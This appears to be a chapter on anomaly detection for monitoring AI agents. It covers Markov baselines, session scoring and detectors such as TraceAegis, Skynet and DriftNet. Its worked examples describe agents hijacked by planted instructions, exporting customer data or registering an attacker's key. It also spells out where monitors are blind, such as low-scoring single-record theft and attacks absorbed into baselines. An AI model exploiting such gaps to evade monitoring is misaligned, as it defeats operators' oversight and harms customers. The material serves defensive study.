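A one-class support vector machine (SVM) runs alongside the rules. It learns a boundary around normal examples and flags whatever falls outside it. The researchers fitted it to 1,200 harmless interactions, using seven features, including token count, response time, refusal and response entropy. The SVM scores one interaction at a time, so only the rules work at the session level.

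The test set had 900 malicious prompts and 200 harmless ones.

| Detector | Malicious prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword filter | 486 (54%) | 6 (3%) |
| Keyword filter and session rules | 567 (63%) | about 14 (7%), from the reported precision |
| Keyword filter, session rules and SVM | 729 (81%) | 22 (11%) |

The SVM added 162 detections and the session rules added 81, about half of them from the rule on refusals. These results modestly support session-level monitoring and more strongly support learning from harmless data alone. However, the malicious prompts came from one public collection and the harmless ones from another, so the SVM may partly have detected the difference between the collections.

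The study underestimates the workload from false alerts. It predicts about 110 false alerts a month at 10,000 queries a day and a false-positive rate of 0.11. If nearly all the queries are harmless, that rate would produce about 1,100 a day. At the study's figure of 15 minutes per alert, analysts would need 275 hours a day to review them. The reported precision of 0.971 doesn't reflect this workload because 82% of the test prompts were attacks.

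### Short sequences of calls

Counts ignore the order of events. Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues studied order in their classic 1996 paper, *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*. They looked at system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open or read a file. They proposed that the short-range order of these calls stays stable while a program runs normally and changes when someone exploits a flaw in it.

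The method slides a window along normal traces and records which calls follow each call at each position, up to a fixed look-ahead. The paper's example of a normal trace is: open, read, mmap, mmap, open, getrlimit, mmap, close. With a look-ahead of three places, the first "open" is followed by "read" at position one and "mmap" at positions two and three. Replacing the fourth call with "open" creates four pairs that are missing from the baseline, such as "read" with "open" two places later. A trace of L calls with a look-ahead of k has k(L − (k + 1)/2) pairs, here 3 × (8 − 2) = 18, so the mismatch rate is 4/18, or 22%.

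For the mail program sendmail, the researchers wrote 112 test messages that covered as many normal variations as possible, including bounced and forwarded mail. The messages produced more than 1.5 million system calls, but the baseline had about 1,500 entries, almost all of which appeared within the first 3,000 calls.

With windows of 11 calls, one attack on sendmail had a mismatch rate of 5.2%, four runs of another had rates between 1.7% and 5.3%, and an attack through an old mail alias had a rate of only 0.3%. An attack on the printing program lpr had a rate of 2.2% against lpr's own baseline. A forwarding loop between two mail accounts, which was a fault and not an attack, had a rate of 2.3%, so no single threshold would have caught all the attacks on sendmail and ignored the fault. The study doesn't give a false-positive rate for everyday mail. Normal sendmail traces had no mismatches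 because the researchers had added every mismatch from their test messages to the baseline.

Forrest and colleagues expected the method to work because most program code is fixed, with system calls at fixed places in it. An agent is less predictable because a language model picks each call and may pick differently when it gets the same question twice, so an agent's sequences will probably vary more than sendmail's. The method also ignores the calls' arguments, and the researchers expected it to miss intruders who use someone else's account and keep the sequence of calls normal.

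Warrender, Forrest and Pearlmutter later compared more elaborate models on a wider range of programs in *Detecting Intrusions Using System Calls*. One method listed the sequences that occurred in normal use, and a variant also treated very rare ones as suspicious. A third method learned rules, and a fourth used a hidden Markov model, which assumes unobserved states behind the calls. Training the hidden Markov model on the largest data set took about two months, compared with a few hours for each of the others. At settings that caught about 95% of intrusions or more, the rare-sequence variant raised more false alarms than the other three, none of which was clearly best. The choice of program affected false alarms more than the choice of model, which is a reason for a builder to spend the first weeks on the data.

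### A Markov model of the support agent

A list of observed transitions doesn't distinguish one that occurred once from one that occurred a thousand times. Forrest and colleagues suggested a Markov chain, which also uses the frequency of each transition. In a first-order Markov chain, the probability of the next call depends only on the current one.

Suppose the shop fits such a model to 2,000 customer sessions about a single parcel. Each session opens one order, so the baseline has 2,000 calls that came directly after read_order. The builder estimates the probability of each next tool as

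P(next tool) = (its count + 1) / (all next calls + number of tools)

Adding one to each count, known as add-one smoothing, keeps a transition that never occurred from having a probability of zero. The surprise of a call is −ln P, which is close to zero for an expected call and grows as the call becomes less likely.

| Call after read_order | Count | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| draft_reply | 1,500 | 0.748 | 0.29 |
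| search_help | 480 | 0.240 | 1.43 |
| send_reply | 20 | 0.010 | 4.56 |
| export_orders | 0 | 0.0005 | 7.60 |

The monitor scores a whole session by adding up the surprise of the calls in it. Suppose that 1,900 of the sessions began with search_orders and the other 100 began with read_order, because those 100 customers had given an order number. Suppose also that a help search always led to a draft, and a draft always led to a sent reply.

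| Step | Ordinary session | Surprise | Hijacked session | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | search_orders | 0.05 | search_orders | 0.05 |
| 2 | read_order | 0.00 | read_order | 0.00 |
| 3 | search_help | 1.43 | export_orders | 7.60 |
| 4 | draft_reply | 0.01 | draft_reply | 1.79 |
| 5 | send_reply | 0.00 | send_reply | 0.00 |
| Sum, before rounding | | 1.50 | | 9.45 |
| Average per call | | 0.30 | | 1.89 |

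The draft in the hijacked session adds 1.79 because the baseline has no record of what follows an export, so smoothing gives each of the six tools a probability of 1/6.

The surprise of an unseen call depends on the amount of training data. With 200 observed calls after read_order instead of 2,000, the export would score 5.33. A score of 6 can therefore mean different things for two agents. Missed attacks in the training data also lower the score. If 20 earlier exports had followed read_order unnoticed, the next one would score 4.57, about the same as a reply sent without a draft. Stealing a single customer's address follows an everyday sequence of calls, so it scores 0.35 in total, less than the ordinary session in the table.

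### Why session length matters

A sum grows with session length. Suppose a harmless session of another agent has 40 calls with an average surprise of 0.3. Its sum is 12, higher than the hijacked session's. Dividing by the number of calls corrects this but dilutes a short attack. If the five hijacked calls were among 200 and the other 195 averaged 0.3, the overall average would be only 0.34.

A better measure for long sessions is the highest sum in any short window of calls. With a window of five calls, the attack scores 9.45 wherever it occurs. Warrender and colleagues similarly counted how many of the last 20 sequences were missing from the baseline, because the mismatches in real intrusions came in clusters. A window of 20 would be too wide for the shop's short sessions.

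Windows bring back a milder version of the length problem, because a long session has more chances to contain a harmless window that scores high. Warrender and colleagues point out that flagging one sequence in a thousand means flagging roughly every trace when traces are about a thousand calls long. The monitor should therefore compare a session's highest window score with the highest scores from calibration sessions of similar length.

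### How much data is enough

The number of sessions needed for a baseline depends on the agent. Warrender and colleagues plotted the number of different sequences against the amount of data, and the curve rose steeply before flattening. They stopped adding data once the rate of new sequences had stayed below one per ten traces for at least ten traces. Because new sequences arrive in bunches, they averaged curves drawn from several random starting points. For sequences of six calls, the printing program needed about 400 traces and sendmail needed 4,190. Even with that much data, sendmail had one of the two worst false-positive rates.

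An agent's builder can use the same curve but should aim for a flatter one. If one new sequence still appears per ten sessions, a monitor that alerts on anything new could flag up to 10% of harmless sessions, or 40 false alerts a day at 400 sessions a day.

A baseline also needs enough sessions to include rare but legitimate behaviour. If one harmless session in 1,000 contains a certain pattern, the chance that none of n sessions contains it is 0.999^n. That chance is about 74% with 300 sessions and about 5% with 3,000.

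### An agent with no history

A new agent has to run before anyone can know what its normal sessions look like. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour both by deliberately exercising programs and by tracing them in live use. An agent's builder can do both. Before launch, employees write test requests for every kind of task, including failed searches, refused permissions and customers who change their minds. A pilot with a small group of users then adds variations the employees didn't think of.

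NabaOS's *Anomaly Detection*, a documentation page for a system that runs agents, describes a 24-hour learning period in which the detector records activity without raising alerts. Afterwards, the detector flags any hour with more than three times the usual number of tool calls, and any tool, file or network domain that the agent uses for the first time. A day is long enough to record when an agent checks e-mail in the morning, but it would almost certainly not include a monthly export. According to the documentation, false alarms are to be expected in the first few days after learning ends.

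It also acknowledges that the detector misses attacks during the learning period. Those attacks then become part of the baseline. Later attacks can also enter the baseline, because the detector adds a new tool to its list of known tools once it is used, even if the alert was justified. A safer design would add the tool only after an analyst approves it. During the learning period, fixed rules have to protect the dangerous tools, for instance by requiring a person's approval for every export.

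### One baseline or many

A single baseline for all of a company's agents gathers data fastest, but it mixes dissimilar sessions. Suppose the shop's support agent has a median of 5 calls per session with a MAD of 1, and a coding agent has a median of 60. A support session with 40 calls scores 23.6 against the support agent's own baseline. It looks unremarkable against a baseline that combines both agents, because many normal coding sessions have 40 calls.

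AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* recommends a separate baseline for each agent, with measurements suited to the kind of agent. A support agent's baseline might count outgoing emails and lookups across customers, a coding agent's might count commits and commands, and a data-analysis agent's might count queries and table joins.

Splitting sessions further by task makes the comparison more precise. An export is unheard of when a customer asks about a parcel but routine when an employee prepares a monthly report. But the monitor has to assign the task type from something the attacker can't change, such as the channel the request came through. If it classified sessions by the tools they used, it would group the hijacked session with the monthly reports and fail to flag it.

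Per-user baselines are harder to justify for detecting hijacks. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (Shavit, 2026) tested them on twelve simulated users, with sessions of about 51 calls assembled from AgentDojo recordings. The detectors compared tool use, arguments and timing over the last 20 events with a baseline from either the earlier part of the same session or 24 past sessions of the same user. The table shows the share of the attacker's calls that each detector flagged when set to flag 5% of harmless calls.

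| Attack | Baseline from the same session | Baseline from the user's past sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Another person takes over partway through | 12% | 24% |
| The user's behaviour shifts gradually | 15% | 13% |
| Planted instructions hijack a task | 11% | 7% |

Random flagging would reach 5%. The user's history helped detect a different person at the keyboard but was almost useless against hijacks. A separate check compared each call with a plan based on the user's request and flagged 76% of the hijacked calls. This suggests the task is a better reference point than the person, although the users were artificial and their habits overlapped. In sessions of about 20 calls, the baseline from the same session was active for only a tenth of the events and did little better than guessing. It couldn't work at all for sessions as short as the shop's.

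Most users also have too few sessions for a baseline of their own. The monitor can instead let a user's history adjust the agent's baseline:

P = (n × user's share + k × agent's share) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of the user's sessions, and k is the weight given to the agent's baseline, measured in sessions. Suppose a business customer asked for a list of its orders in 4 of 10 sessions, while 0.5% of all sessions contain such a request. With k = 50, the estimate is (4 + 0.25) / 60, or about 7%, and the surprise of another request drops from 5.3 to 2.6. The customer sets off fewer false alarms, but a planted instruction to request the same list in one of the customer's sessions will also stand out less.

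## Detectors that learn the structure and meaning of runs

A detector that uses only counts and call sequences can't distinguish a reply that contains the customer's own address from one that contains somebody else's. Researchers have therefore built detectors that also model how a session's steps depend on one another and what the arguments and results mean.

### Harmless runs or labelled attacks

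Papers use the term "anomaly detector" for two kinds of program. The first kind learns only from harmless sessions and flags sessions that differ greatly from them. Strictly speaking, only this kind has a baseline. The second kind learns from sessions labelled as harmless or attacked and looks for what separates the two groups, which makes it a form of misuse detection.

The difference matters because a new monitor usually has no attacks to learn from. The shop has 10,000 past sessions and no recorded hijack, so it could fit a baseline immediately. To train a classifier, it would have to get examples of attacks from elsewhere or create them.

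A detector's description doesn't reliably show whether it learned from labelled attacks or only from normal sessions. *DriftNet* (Pinjari, 2026) lists anomaly detection among its keywords, but its detector learned from labelled attacks. Zavrak makes the opposite mistake in an overview of earlier work, classing TraceAegis as supervised although it derives its rules from normal traces. A buyer should ask which sessions the vendor used to fit the model and which it used to choose the threshold, because a detector that learned only from harmless sessions may still have a threshold chosen using known attacks.

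### TraceAegis: rules recovered from normal traces

*TraceAegis*, by researchers at the National University of Singapore and the Chinese company Ant Group, needs only each tool's input and output and the order of the calls, all of which a gateway between an agent and its tools can record. The paper's main example is a clinic agent that reads a patient's description of symptoms and prepares a checklist for the visit. The agent calls one tool to get the accepted symptom keywords and another to find the right departments. It then calls a separate checklist tool for each department, of which there are 18.

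A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may call either first. A baseline that lists whole sequences would have to include every possible order, which means 18 × 17 = 306 sequences for two departments and 4,896 for three. TraceAegis avoids this by breaking the traces into smaller pieces:

1. **Levels.** The program gives each tool the earliest position it has in any normal trace. Orthopaedics comes third in some traces and fourth in others, and so does psychiatry, so both get level 3. The program then adjusts the levels until the numbers along every trace never fall and never skip one. The keyword tool ends up on level 1, the department finder on level 2 and all the departments on level 3.
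2. **Execution units.** The program cuts each trace into paths with one tool per level. The patient's trace becomes "keywords, finder, orthopaedics" and "keywords, finder, psychiatry". Eighteen such units cover every combination of departments.
3. **Rules.** A language model reduces each unit to a rule, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It then merges rules that share a sequence of tools, for example into "knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics", and drops conditions that appear in only a few cases.
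4. **Checks.** The program cuts a new session into units and flags it if any unit is new. If all the units are familiar, a language model compares their content with the rules. A session that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the order check and fails the content check.

In the shop, no normal session goes from an export to a reply, so the order check would catch the hijacked session. The content check might also catch the theft of a single address if the language model had derived a rule that replies go to the customer named on the order.

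Each unit describes only one branch, so a session that opens thirty orders contains the same familiar unit thirty times, and the monitor still needs a count to detect the repetition. The content check allows extra items, so it might miss the attack on the invoice agent, which added an extra argument to an ordinary call.

The levels also merge when tools alternate. If a coding agent reads a file, edits it and reads it again, reading and editing must share a level because level numbers can never fall. After enough such sessions, nearly all the tools share one level, and the order check does little more than test whether the agent has used a tool before.

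The researchers tested the method on the clinic agent and on an agent that submits purchase requests for a car manufacturer. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal traces had an unfamiliar order of calls. The others had a familiar order but the wrong content, such as back pain that led to psychiatry. The main measure is F1, which combines recall (the share of abnormal sessions that the detector flags) with precision (the share of flagged sessions that are abnormal):

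F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table shows the results with DeepSeek-V3 as the language model.

| Measure | Clinic agent | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| F1 of TraceAegis | 0.965 | 0.932 |
| F1 of DeepSeek-V3 without TraceAegis | 0.850 | 0.842 |
| Unfamiliar orders caught | 141 of 150 | 150 of 150 |
| Familiar orders with wrong content caught | 148 of 150 | 130 of 150 |
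| Normal traces flagged | about 3% | about 7% |

The paper's introduction rounds the F1 scores to 0.93 and 0.96 but assigns them to the wrong agents. The paper doesn't state the share of normal traces flagged, but it follows from the precision, recall and accuracy, which fit a test with about 300 normal traces. At the shop's 400 sessions a day, flagging 3% would mean 12 false alerts a day, and flagging 7% would mean 28.

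Accuracy depends heavily on the language model. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, F1 was only 0.81 for the clinic agent and 0.74 for the purchasing agent. Cutting traces into units contributed more than the content rules did. With DeepSeek-V3, F1 on the clinic traces fell from 0.965 to 0.756 without the units and to 0.908 without the rules.

The researchers also attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in a technology company's code. In one attack, a configuration file in a public repository caused the agent to write its report before running the test the report should have covered. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences. The paper gives no count of false alarms for this trial, so the result supports the method's recall but not its precision.

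TraceAegis is designed to add relations between tools as it processes more normal traces, and never to remove them. This keeps rare but legitimate behaviour in the baseline. But a sequence from a single missed attack, or from a procedure the company has abandoned, also stays permitted until someone rebuilds the baseline.

### Skynet: distance from many kinds of normal

*Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses distances instead of rules. Its detector turns each session into a graph. Each node is a step, which can be a plan, a tool call, a message between agents or a system event. The connections show which step came next, which agent delegated work to which, and where data went. In the shop's hijacked session, one connection would run from export_orders to draft_reply, because the download link passes between them.

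Two neural networks, called encoders, then convert the graph into lists of numbers. The semantic encoder uses labels such as the agent's role, the kind of action, the tool and whether the call succeeded. The structural encoder uses each step's place in the graph, such as its number of connections, its distance from the beginning and end, and the steps that depend on it. The encoders are separate because an attack may change only the labels or only the structure.

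The encoders learn without any recorded attacks by comparing harmless sessions with altered copies of them. Some alterations keep the session normal. For example, the program rewords a note, swaps two independent steps or cuts the session short. Other alterations break exactly one regularity:

- an agent does work that belongs to another agent's role;
- a step takes its data from an unusual source;
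- a handover between agents is missing or superfluous;
- retries continue far longer than they normally would.

Training pulls each session towards its normal copy and pushes it away from the broken ones and from other sessions. For one session and one encoder, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −ln [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the session's similarity to its normal copy, each s⁻ is its similarity to something it should differ from, and τ controls how strongly close matches count. Suppose τ is 0.1, s⁺ is 0.9 and there is a single broken copy with a similarity of 0.85. The loss is 0.47. If training lowers the broken copy's similarity to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.02. Skynet therefore learns from harmless sessions alone, but its training reflects the designers' ideas about what an attack would break.

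After training, a standard clustering method (k-means) sorts the harmless sessions into 150 groups, and the centre of each group becomes a normal mode. The anomaly score is the squared distance from a new session's numbers, z, to the nearest centre, c:

score = min over k of ‖z − c_k‖²

Using many centres separates dissimilar sessions, such as the shop's parcel questions and monthly exports. When the researchers replaced the 150 centres with one, recall fell from 94.8% to 65.6%.

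The threshold is a high quantile of the harmless training scores. With 4,494 training sessions, for example, a 99% quantile would leave about 45 above the threshold. Although the same sessions were used to train the model and set the threshold, the false-positive rate stayed near its target. Of 562 held-out harmless sessions, 5 (0.89%) raised an alert. With so few alerts, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.1%.

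| Source of the abnormal sessions | Number | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, safety tests | 111 | 100% |
| AgentErrorBench, agents' own mistakes | 200 | 100% |
| ATBench, attacks and failures of many kinds | 497 | 82.7% |
| ATBench, indirect prompt injection only | 77 | 74.0% |
| All three collections | 808 | 89.4% |

Indirect prompt injection had the lowest recall of ATBench's eight categories. Zhang and colleagues explain that these sessions closely resemble harmless ones and recommend adding checks that examine the content.

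The choice of test sessions is a reason for caution about the false-positive rate. The harmless sessions came from collections of household, science and shopping tasks, while the abnormal ones came from elsewhere, so Skynet may partly have detected the difference between collections. ATBench also contains about 500 safe sessions, which would have made a harder test. Zavrak used those sessions, and the best classifier reached an AUROC of only 0.784 even with labelled training data. It caught 61% of the unsafe sessions and flagged 21% of the safe ones.

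Zhang and colleagues also ran other detectors on the same data. TraceAegis caught 96.4% of the abnormal sessions in Agent-SafetyBench but only 34.6% of those in ATBench, with a false-positive rate of 3.4%. TraceAegis relies on a stable workflow, so this was a difficult setting for it. A general-purpose graph detector caught 84.3% of the ATBench sessions, slightly more than Skynet, but flagged 2.1% of harmless sessions. The researchers tuned its threshold differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Skynet's advantage on ATBench is fewer false alarms.

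Skynet can score a session when it ends or rescore it after every step. Scoring a finished session takes 0.08 seconds on average. Rescoring at step 20 takes 0.10 seconds on average, but 5% of the time it takes more than half a second. The paper doesn't give a false-positive rate for running sessions. That rate could be higher than for finished sessions, because a session of twenty steps has twenty chances to cross the threshold.

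### An automaton, an autoencoder and a record of where data came from

A simpler way to represent a workflow is a finite automaton, a map of states in which each permitted call leads to exactly one next state. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) proposes building one from verified harmless tool calls for agents that follow structured workflows. The automaton defines the permitted sequences of calls and the limits on their arguments. The slow analysis happens in advance, so a gateway only has to look up each call in a table, which takes the same time however much history went into the table.

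In the shop, once the agent has opened a customer's order, the automaton could permit a help search, a draft or a reply but refuse an export. It could also limit an employee's export to one month of orders. Unlike the Markov model, it would not use how often each call occurred in normal use. Because it works as a firewall, it would block a new but legitimate request rather than only alert an analyst. The customer who wants last year's orders would get no answer until someone changed the automaton.

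*Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) uses a neural network to cover more varied runs. It starts from an embedding of each step, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Advani first averaged the embeddings of all steps in a run and gave the result to an isolation forest. This reached an F1 of 0.53, below the roughly 0.63 that flagging every run would have scored. Averaging had hidden the abnormal steps among the normal ones.

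Trajectory Guard instead processes the steps in order with a recurrent autoencoder, which compresses the whole run into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the sequence from them. Because it learned from 5,752 good runs, it should rebuild familiar sequences well and unfamiliar ones badly. Another part of the network places the user's task in the same 128-number space, and training moves each task closer to its own run and away from the runs of other tasks. On a validation set, the rebuilding error alone gave an F1 of 0.75, the match with the task gave 0.82, and the two together gave 0.92.

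Most of the evidence concerns mistakes rather than attacks. Advani used the language model GPT-5 to insert one to three wrong steps into good runs, such as a search for new apps in the middle of a request about phone charges. On held-out runs of this kind, the detector's F1 was 0.92, and its reported precision and recall imply that it flagged roughly one good run in twenty. Advani had chosen the threshold on a validation set whose errors were generated the same way, so the threshold was already suited to such errors. The detector also caught 86% of 3,802 attacked runs from RAS-Eval, a separate security collection, but Advani did not measure the false-positive rate there.

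Performance also declined as runs got longer, from an F1 of 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more, because the network represents a run of any length with only 128 numbers. This seriously limits its use for agents that work for hours.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) focuses on provenance, which means recording where each argument value came from. In the shop, an employee's export and the hijacked one can have the same tool and the same argument, "range: all". In one case the value comes from an employee's request, and in the other from a paragraph in a customer's e-mail. *Agent-Sentry* uses such differences in three stages:

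- a classifier labels each proposed action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous;
- an ambiguous action passes if its argument values are on an approved list and come from trusted sources;
- a language model compares any remaining action with the user's request.

This arrangement uses the expensive language model only for cases that other checks can't settle. It depends on reliable provenance, which is hard to get when a language model reads the source and writes the call. Zavrak links two calls if a piece of the earlier call's result appears word for word in the later call's arguments. That works for file names and order numbers but misses values that the agent has reworded or calculated.

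### What labels add

A detector trained on labelled steps can learn where an attack begins as well as whether one occurred. DriftNet labels each step as harmless, the point of injection, hijacked, or a failed injection. Pinjari trained and tested it on AgentDrift's artificial runs, with no task appearing in both the training and test sets. DriftNet reached an F1 of 0.983 and found the exact injection point in 98.7% of attacked runs. It raised no alert on 218 runs in which the agent had resisted the attack, and flagged 2.9% of the hard negatives.

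The information about individual steps would save an analyst a lot of reading. But these runs all come from one collection, and attacks from another source may be much harder to detect.

In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use labelled runs to train a detector of agents' own errors. They took good runs, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. The errors included wrong arguments, pointless loops and continuing after the task was finished. The resulting collection has 63,484 runs, half of them good. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, on nine tenths of the runs and tested it on the rest. TrajAD reached an F1 of 0.818 on the test runs, compared with 0.704 for the same model without this training.

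TrajAD located and described the error correctly in 53.8% of cases, while none of the untrained models reached 10%. An agent could use the error's location to return to the step before it instead of starting over. When Liu and colleagues left one field of work out of the training data, TrajAD still detected errors there about as well (an F1 of 0.831 compared with 0.838), but it located only 38.3% of them instead of 52.5%. These results don't measure how well TrajAD catches attackers.

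Advani's isolation forest failed on averaged embeddings, but Zavrak's tree-based classifier, trained with labels, used the averages and maximums of similar embeddings and reached an AUROC of 0.975 on tasks absent from training. It caught 93% of attacked sessions and flagged 7% of harmless ones. Labels help because they let a classifier learn which of the 1,536 numbers separate attacks from normal use, while an isolation forest splits the data at random. The maximums also help, because one odd step can change a maximum even when it barely moves the average.

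Graph structure added little in Zavrak's tests. The best graph network reached an AUROC of 0.917, the same as logistic regression without a graph. TraceAegis and Skynet both did worse without their structural parts, but most of Zavrak's attacks didn't change the pattern of calls, so the classifiers could find most of what they needed in the text. Even so, a graph network that used the text caught just 37% of attacks that changed only the arguments, for example by replacing one file path with another. That figure comes from only 57 sessions.

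Zavrak also found that training on harmless sessions first generally didn't reduce the number of labels needed when at least 5% of the labels were available. On RAS-Eval, training with a tenth of the labels (a few hundred sessions) gave an AUROC of 0.800, and training with all of them gave 0.944. About 86% of the sessions in that collection are attacks, so the shop would have to stage hundreds of attacks on its own agent to assemble a similar set.

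### Fixed workflows and open-ended work

The methods differ most in the data they need and in what they can tell an analyst.

| Detector | Training data | Cost per session | What the analyst gets | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton, Dang | Verified harmless calls | One table lookup per call | The call or argument outside the permitted range | Fixed workflows |
| *TraceAegis* | Normal traces | Lookups, then language-model calls | The new unit, or the rule that failed and a written reason | Fixed workflows with some branches |
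| Trajectory Guard, Advani | Good runs, and artificial errors for the threshold | 0.03 s with a graphics processor, 0.16 s without | A score | Short runs with a clearly stated task |
| Skynet, Zhang and colleagues | Harmless sessions of many kinds | 0.08 s on average | A distance from the nearest normal mode | Varied work, several agents |
| Tree-based classifier, Zavrak | Labelled sessions | Mostly the embeddings of arguments and results | A score | Attacks similar to the labelled ones |
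| DriftNet, Pinjari | Runs with a label on every step | A network with under two million parameters, plus embeddings | The injection point and the hijacked steps | Attacks similar to the labelled ones |
| TrajAD, Liu and colleagues | Labelled errors | A four-billion-parameter language model at every check | The step that went wrong and a description | Finding an agent's own mistakes |

For an agent like the shop's, which handles a few kinds of request in much the same way each time, explicit rules are the better choice. An analyst can read a rule, see why it flagged a session and correct it. The builder should add counts for what the rules leave out, such as the number of orders opened. Skynet's distance doesn't show why a session was flagged, though the monitor could display the nearest normal sessions beside it for comparison.

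An agent that does open-ended work, such as a coding assistant, may never repeat a sequence of actions. An automaton would reject too many of its normal runs, and TraceAegis's levels would merge until its order check allowed almost anything. A detector with many normal modes suits such an agent better in principle, but Skynet learned from household, science and shopping tasks, so its results are weak evidence of how it would perform over months of real coding sessions.

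Across open-ended sessions, the features that remain comparable are how the actions relate to the user's request and where their arguments came from. Trajectory Guard, *Agent-Sentry* and AlignmentCheck all use the request, and AlignmentCheck needs no baseline. For a coding assistant, a builder should therefore record the request and the source of each argument before developing a more elaborate model of the action sequence.

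## Which deviations point to an attack

A high anomaly score means a session is unusual, but most unusual sessions are harmless. To find the attacks, the monitor or an analyst has to look at how each unusual session differs from the baseline and what could have caused the difference.

### Unusual does not mean malicious

This problem is older than AI agents. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect network intruders, although researchers had published many such detectors. Part of their answer was that normal traffic, even within one network, can change widely from hour to hour in the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications, so harmless activity that no one has recorded before keeps turning up. A detector that treats everything outside its training data as an attack assumes a "closed world",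 in which the training data cover all normal behaviour.

They also described a semantic gap. The detector reports that something is different, but the operator needs to know what it means. Heavy file-sharing might break the rules at a company but be routine at a university, even though the traffic could look the same.

An agent with one job is probably more regular than a network. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six language models the same 19 office tasks, ten times each, for a total of 1,140 runs. The tools were simulations that always returned the same result for the same input, so any variation came from the models. Yagubyan compared the order of tool calls in pairs of runs:

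similarity = 1 − (calls to insert, delete or replace) / (length of the longer run)

The average similarity was 0.87, and 0.79 for vague requests such as help with preparing for tomorrow's meetings. The shop's hijacked session has a similarity of 0.80 to the ordinary one, because one call in five is different. Two harmless runs of the same vague request therefore differ about as much, on average, as this attack differs from normal use. Real sessions will vary more, because users don't all ask for the same 19 things.

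Arguments varied more than the order of calls. On average, two runs shared 69% of their arguments, but only 52% when the request was vague. Much of the difference was in the wording of searches, the format of dates and the text of messages, and it didn't predict whether the agent got the task right. A monitor should therefore convert dates and names to a standard form, give little weight to free text, and concentrate on arguments with an exact meaning, such as recipients, order numbers and ranges.

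A security monitor should check more than the first two calls of a session. Yagubyan also suggests checking only those two, because 60% of the differences between runs began there. But even the hard tasks averaged only three calls, so the first two were most of the run. A planted instruction can't affect the agent until the agent has read it, and the first two calls of the shop's hijacked session are normal.

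The semantic gap is narrower for agents than for networks. A record of network connections rarely shows what each connection was for, but an agent's trace can include the user's request, the name of each tool and the arguments. An analyst can then compare an export with the request that led to it, but still needs the shop's rules, which the trace doesn't contain, to judge whether the export was acceptable. Sommer and Paxson's objection is therefore weaker for an agent with a narrow job and full records, but applies almost fully to a general assistant whose owner keeps only metadata.

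Harmless sessions that resemble attacks, called hard negatives, strongly affect how many alerts are real. Abbasi and colleagues kept one detector and its threshold fixed, assumed that 2% of sessions were attacks, and changed only the share of hard negatives among the harmless sessions. Between 3.9% and 11.7% of alerts were real, depending on that share.

### Possible causes of each deviation

The table lists the main kinds of deviation. A poisoned tool is one whose description or results an attacker has altered, as in the invoice case.

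| Deviation | Possible attack | Harmless cause | Evidence that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tool never used in this kind of task | Planted instructions | A rare but genuine request | Whether the user asked for this, and what the agent read just before the call |
| A changed order of calls | Planted instructions or a poisoned tool | A new model version, or a vague request | What changed when the new order first appeared, and who changed it |
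| An unusual argument or destination | A poisoned tool | A new supplier, or a customer's second address | Whether the value came from the user or a trusted record |
| More data than the task needs | Theft through planted instructions or stolen credentials | A broad question | How many records the answer required, and where the data went |
| Repetition | Scraping (copying a data source piece by piece) | Retries, or an agent stuck in a loop | Whether the arguments change from call to call |
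| New timing | Stolen credentials | A scheduled job, or a user in another time zone | What started the session, and from which device |
| Higher cost | Deliberate exhaustion of resources | A long document or a loop | Which input caused the extra work |
| A new topic or higher privileges in later turns | Multi-turn manipulation | A second errand | Whether the user's account has the rights that the messages claim |

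Hunt names several of the same signs and adds that configuration drift, meaning gradual changes to an agent's settings, can also produce them. In IT Brew's *Telling the difference between an attacker and an internal AI agent*, Jon Baker of the security firm AttackIQ advises looking at what happened before and after a questionable attempt to reach a system. Without that context, an outside attacker working through an agent may look much like a company's own agent trying to exceed its limits.

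When an attack uses planted instructions, the event just before the deviation is often the most useful evidence. *AgentTracer* (2026) describes an agent that reads a software release page containing a malicious instruction. The agent registers an attacker's login key and clears its own working memory while continuing the user's task, so harmless and malicious calls alternate in the log. A satisfied user is therefore weak evidence that a session was safe. An analyst should start from the first call that does nothing for the user's task and read backwards to the last outside content the agent received before it.

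When the order of calls changes in many sessions, the changes may share a cause. If half of the shop's sessions start to skip the help search on the afternoon a new model version goes live, the update is the likely reason. But a poisoned tool can also change many sessions at once, because every agent that uses the tool reads the altered description. The monitor should therefore check whether the change coincided with one of the company's releases and whether the tool descriptions still match their stored fingerprints. An update is less likely to explain calls that come in a familiar order but have the wrong content, which *TraceAegis* checks for separately.

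Dividing the number of records an agent opened by the number the request called for helps show whether it read too much. A question about a parcel calls for one order, so an agent that opens thirty has a ratio of 30. However, if an analyst asks the invoice agent whether any supplier has charged twice for the same delivery, the agent has good reason to open thousands of invoices. The monitor therefore needs to estimate how many records a request calls for, and a rough estimate is usually enough to distinguish a request that needs one record from one that needs thousands.

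Many agents work around the clock, so unusual timing helps detect attacks only when considered together with what started the session. A scheduled run that starts on time at 3 a.m. is ordinary, but a run at the same hour from a device the user has never signed in from may mean someone has stolen the user's credentials.

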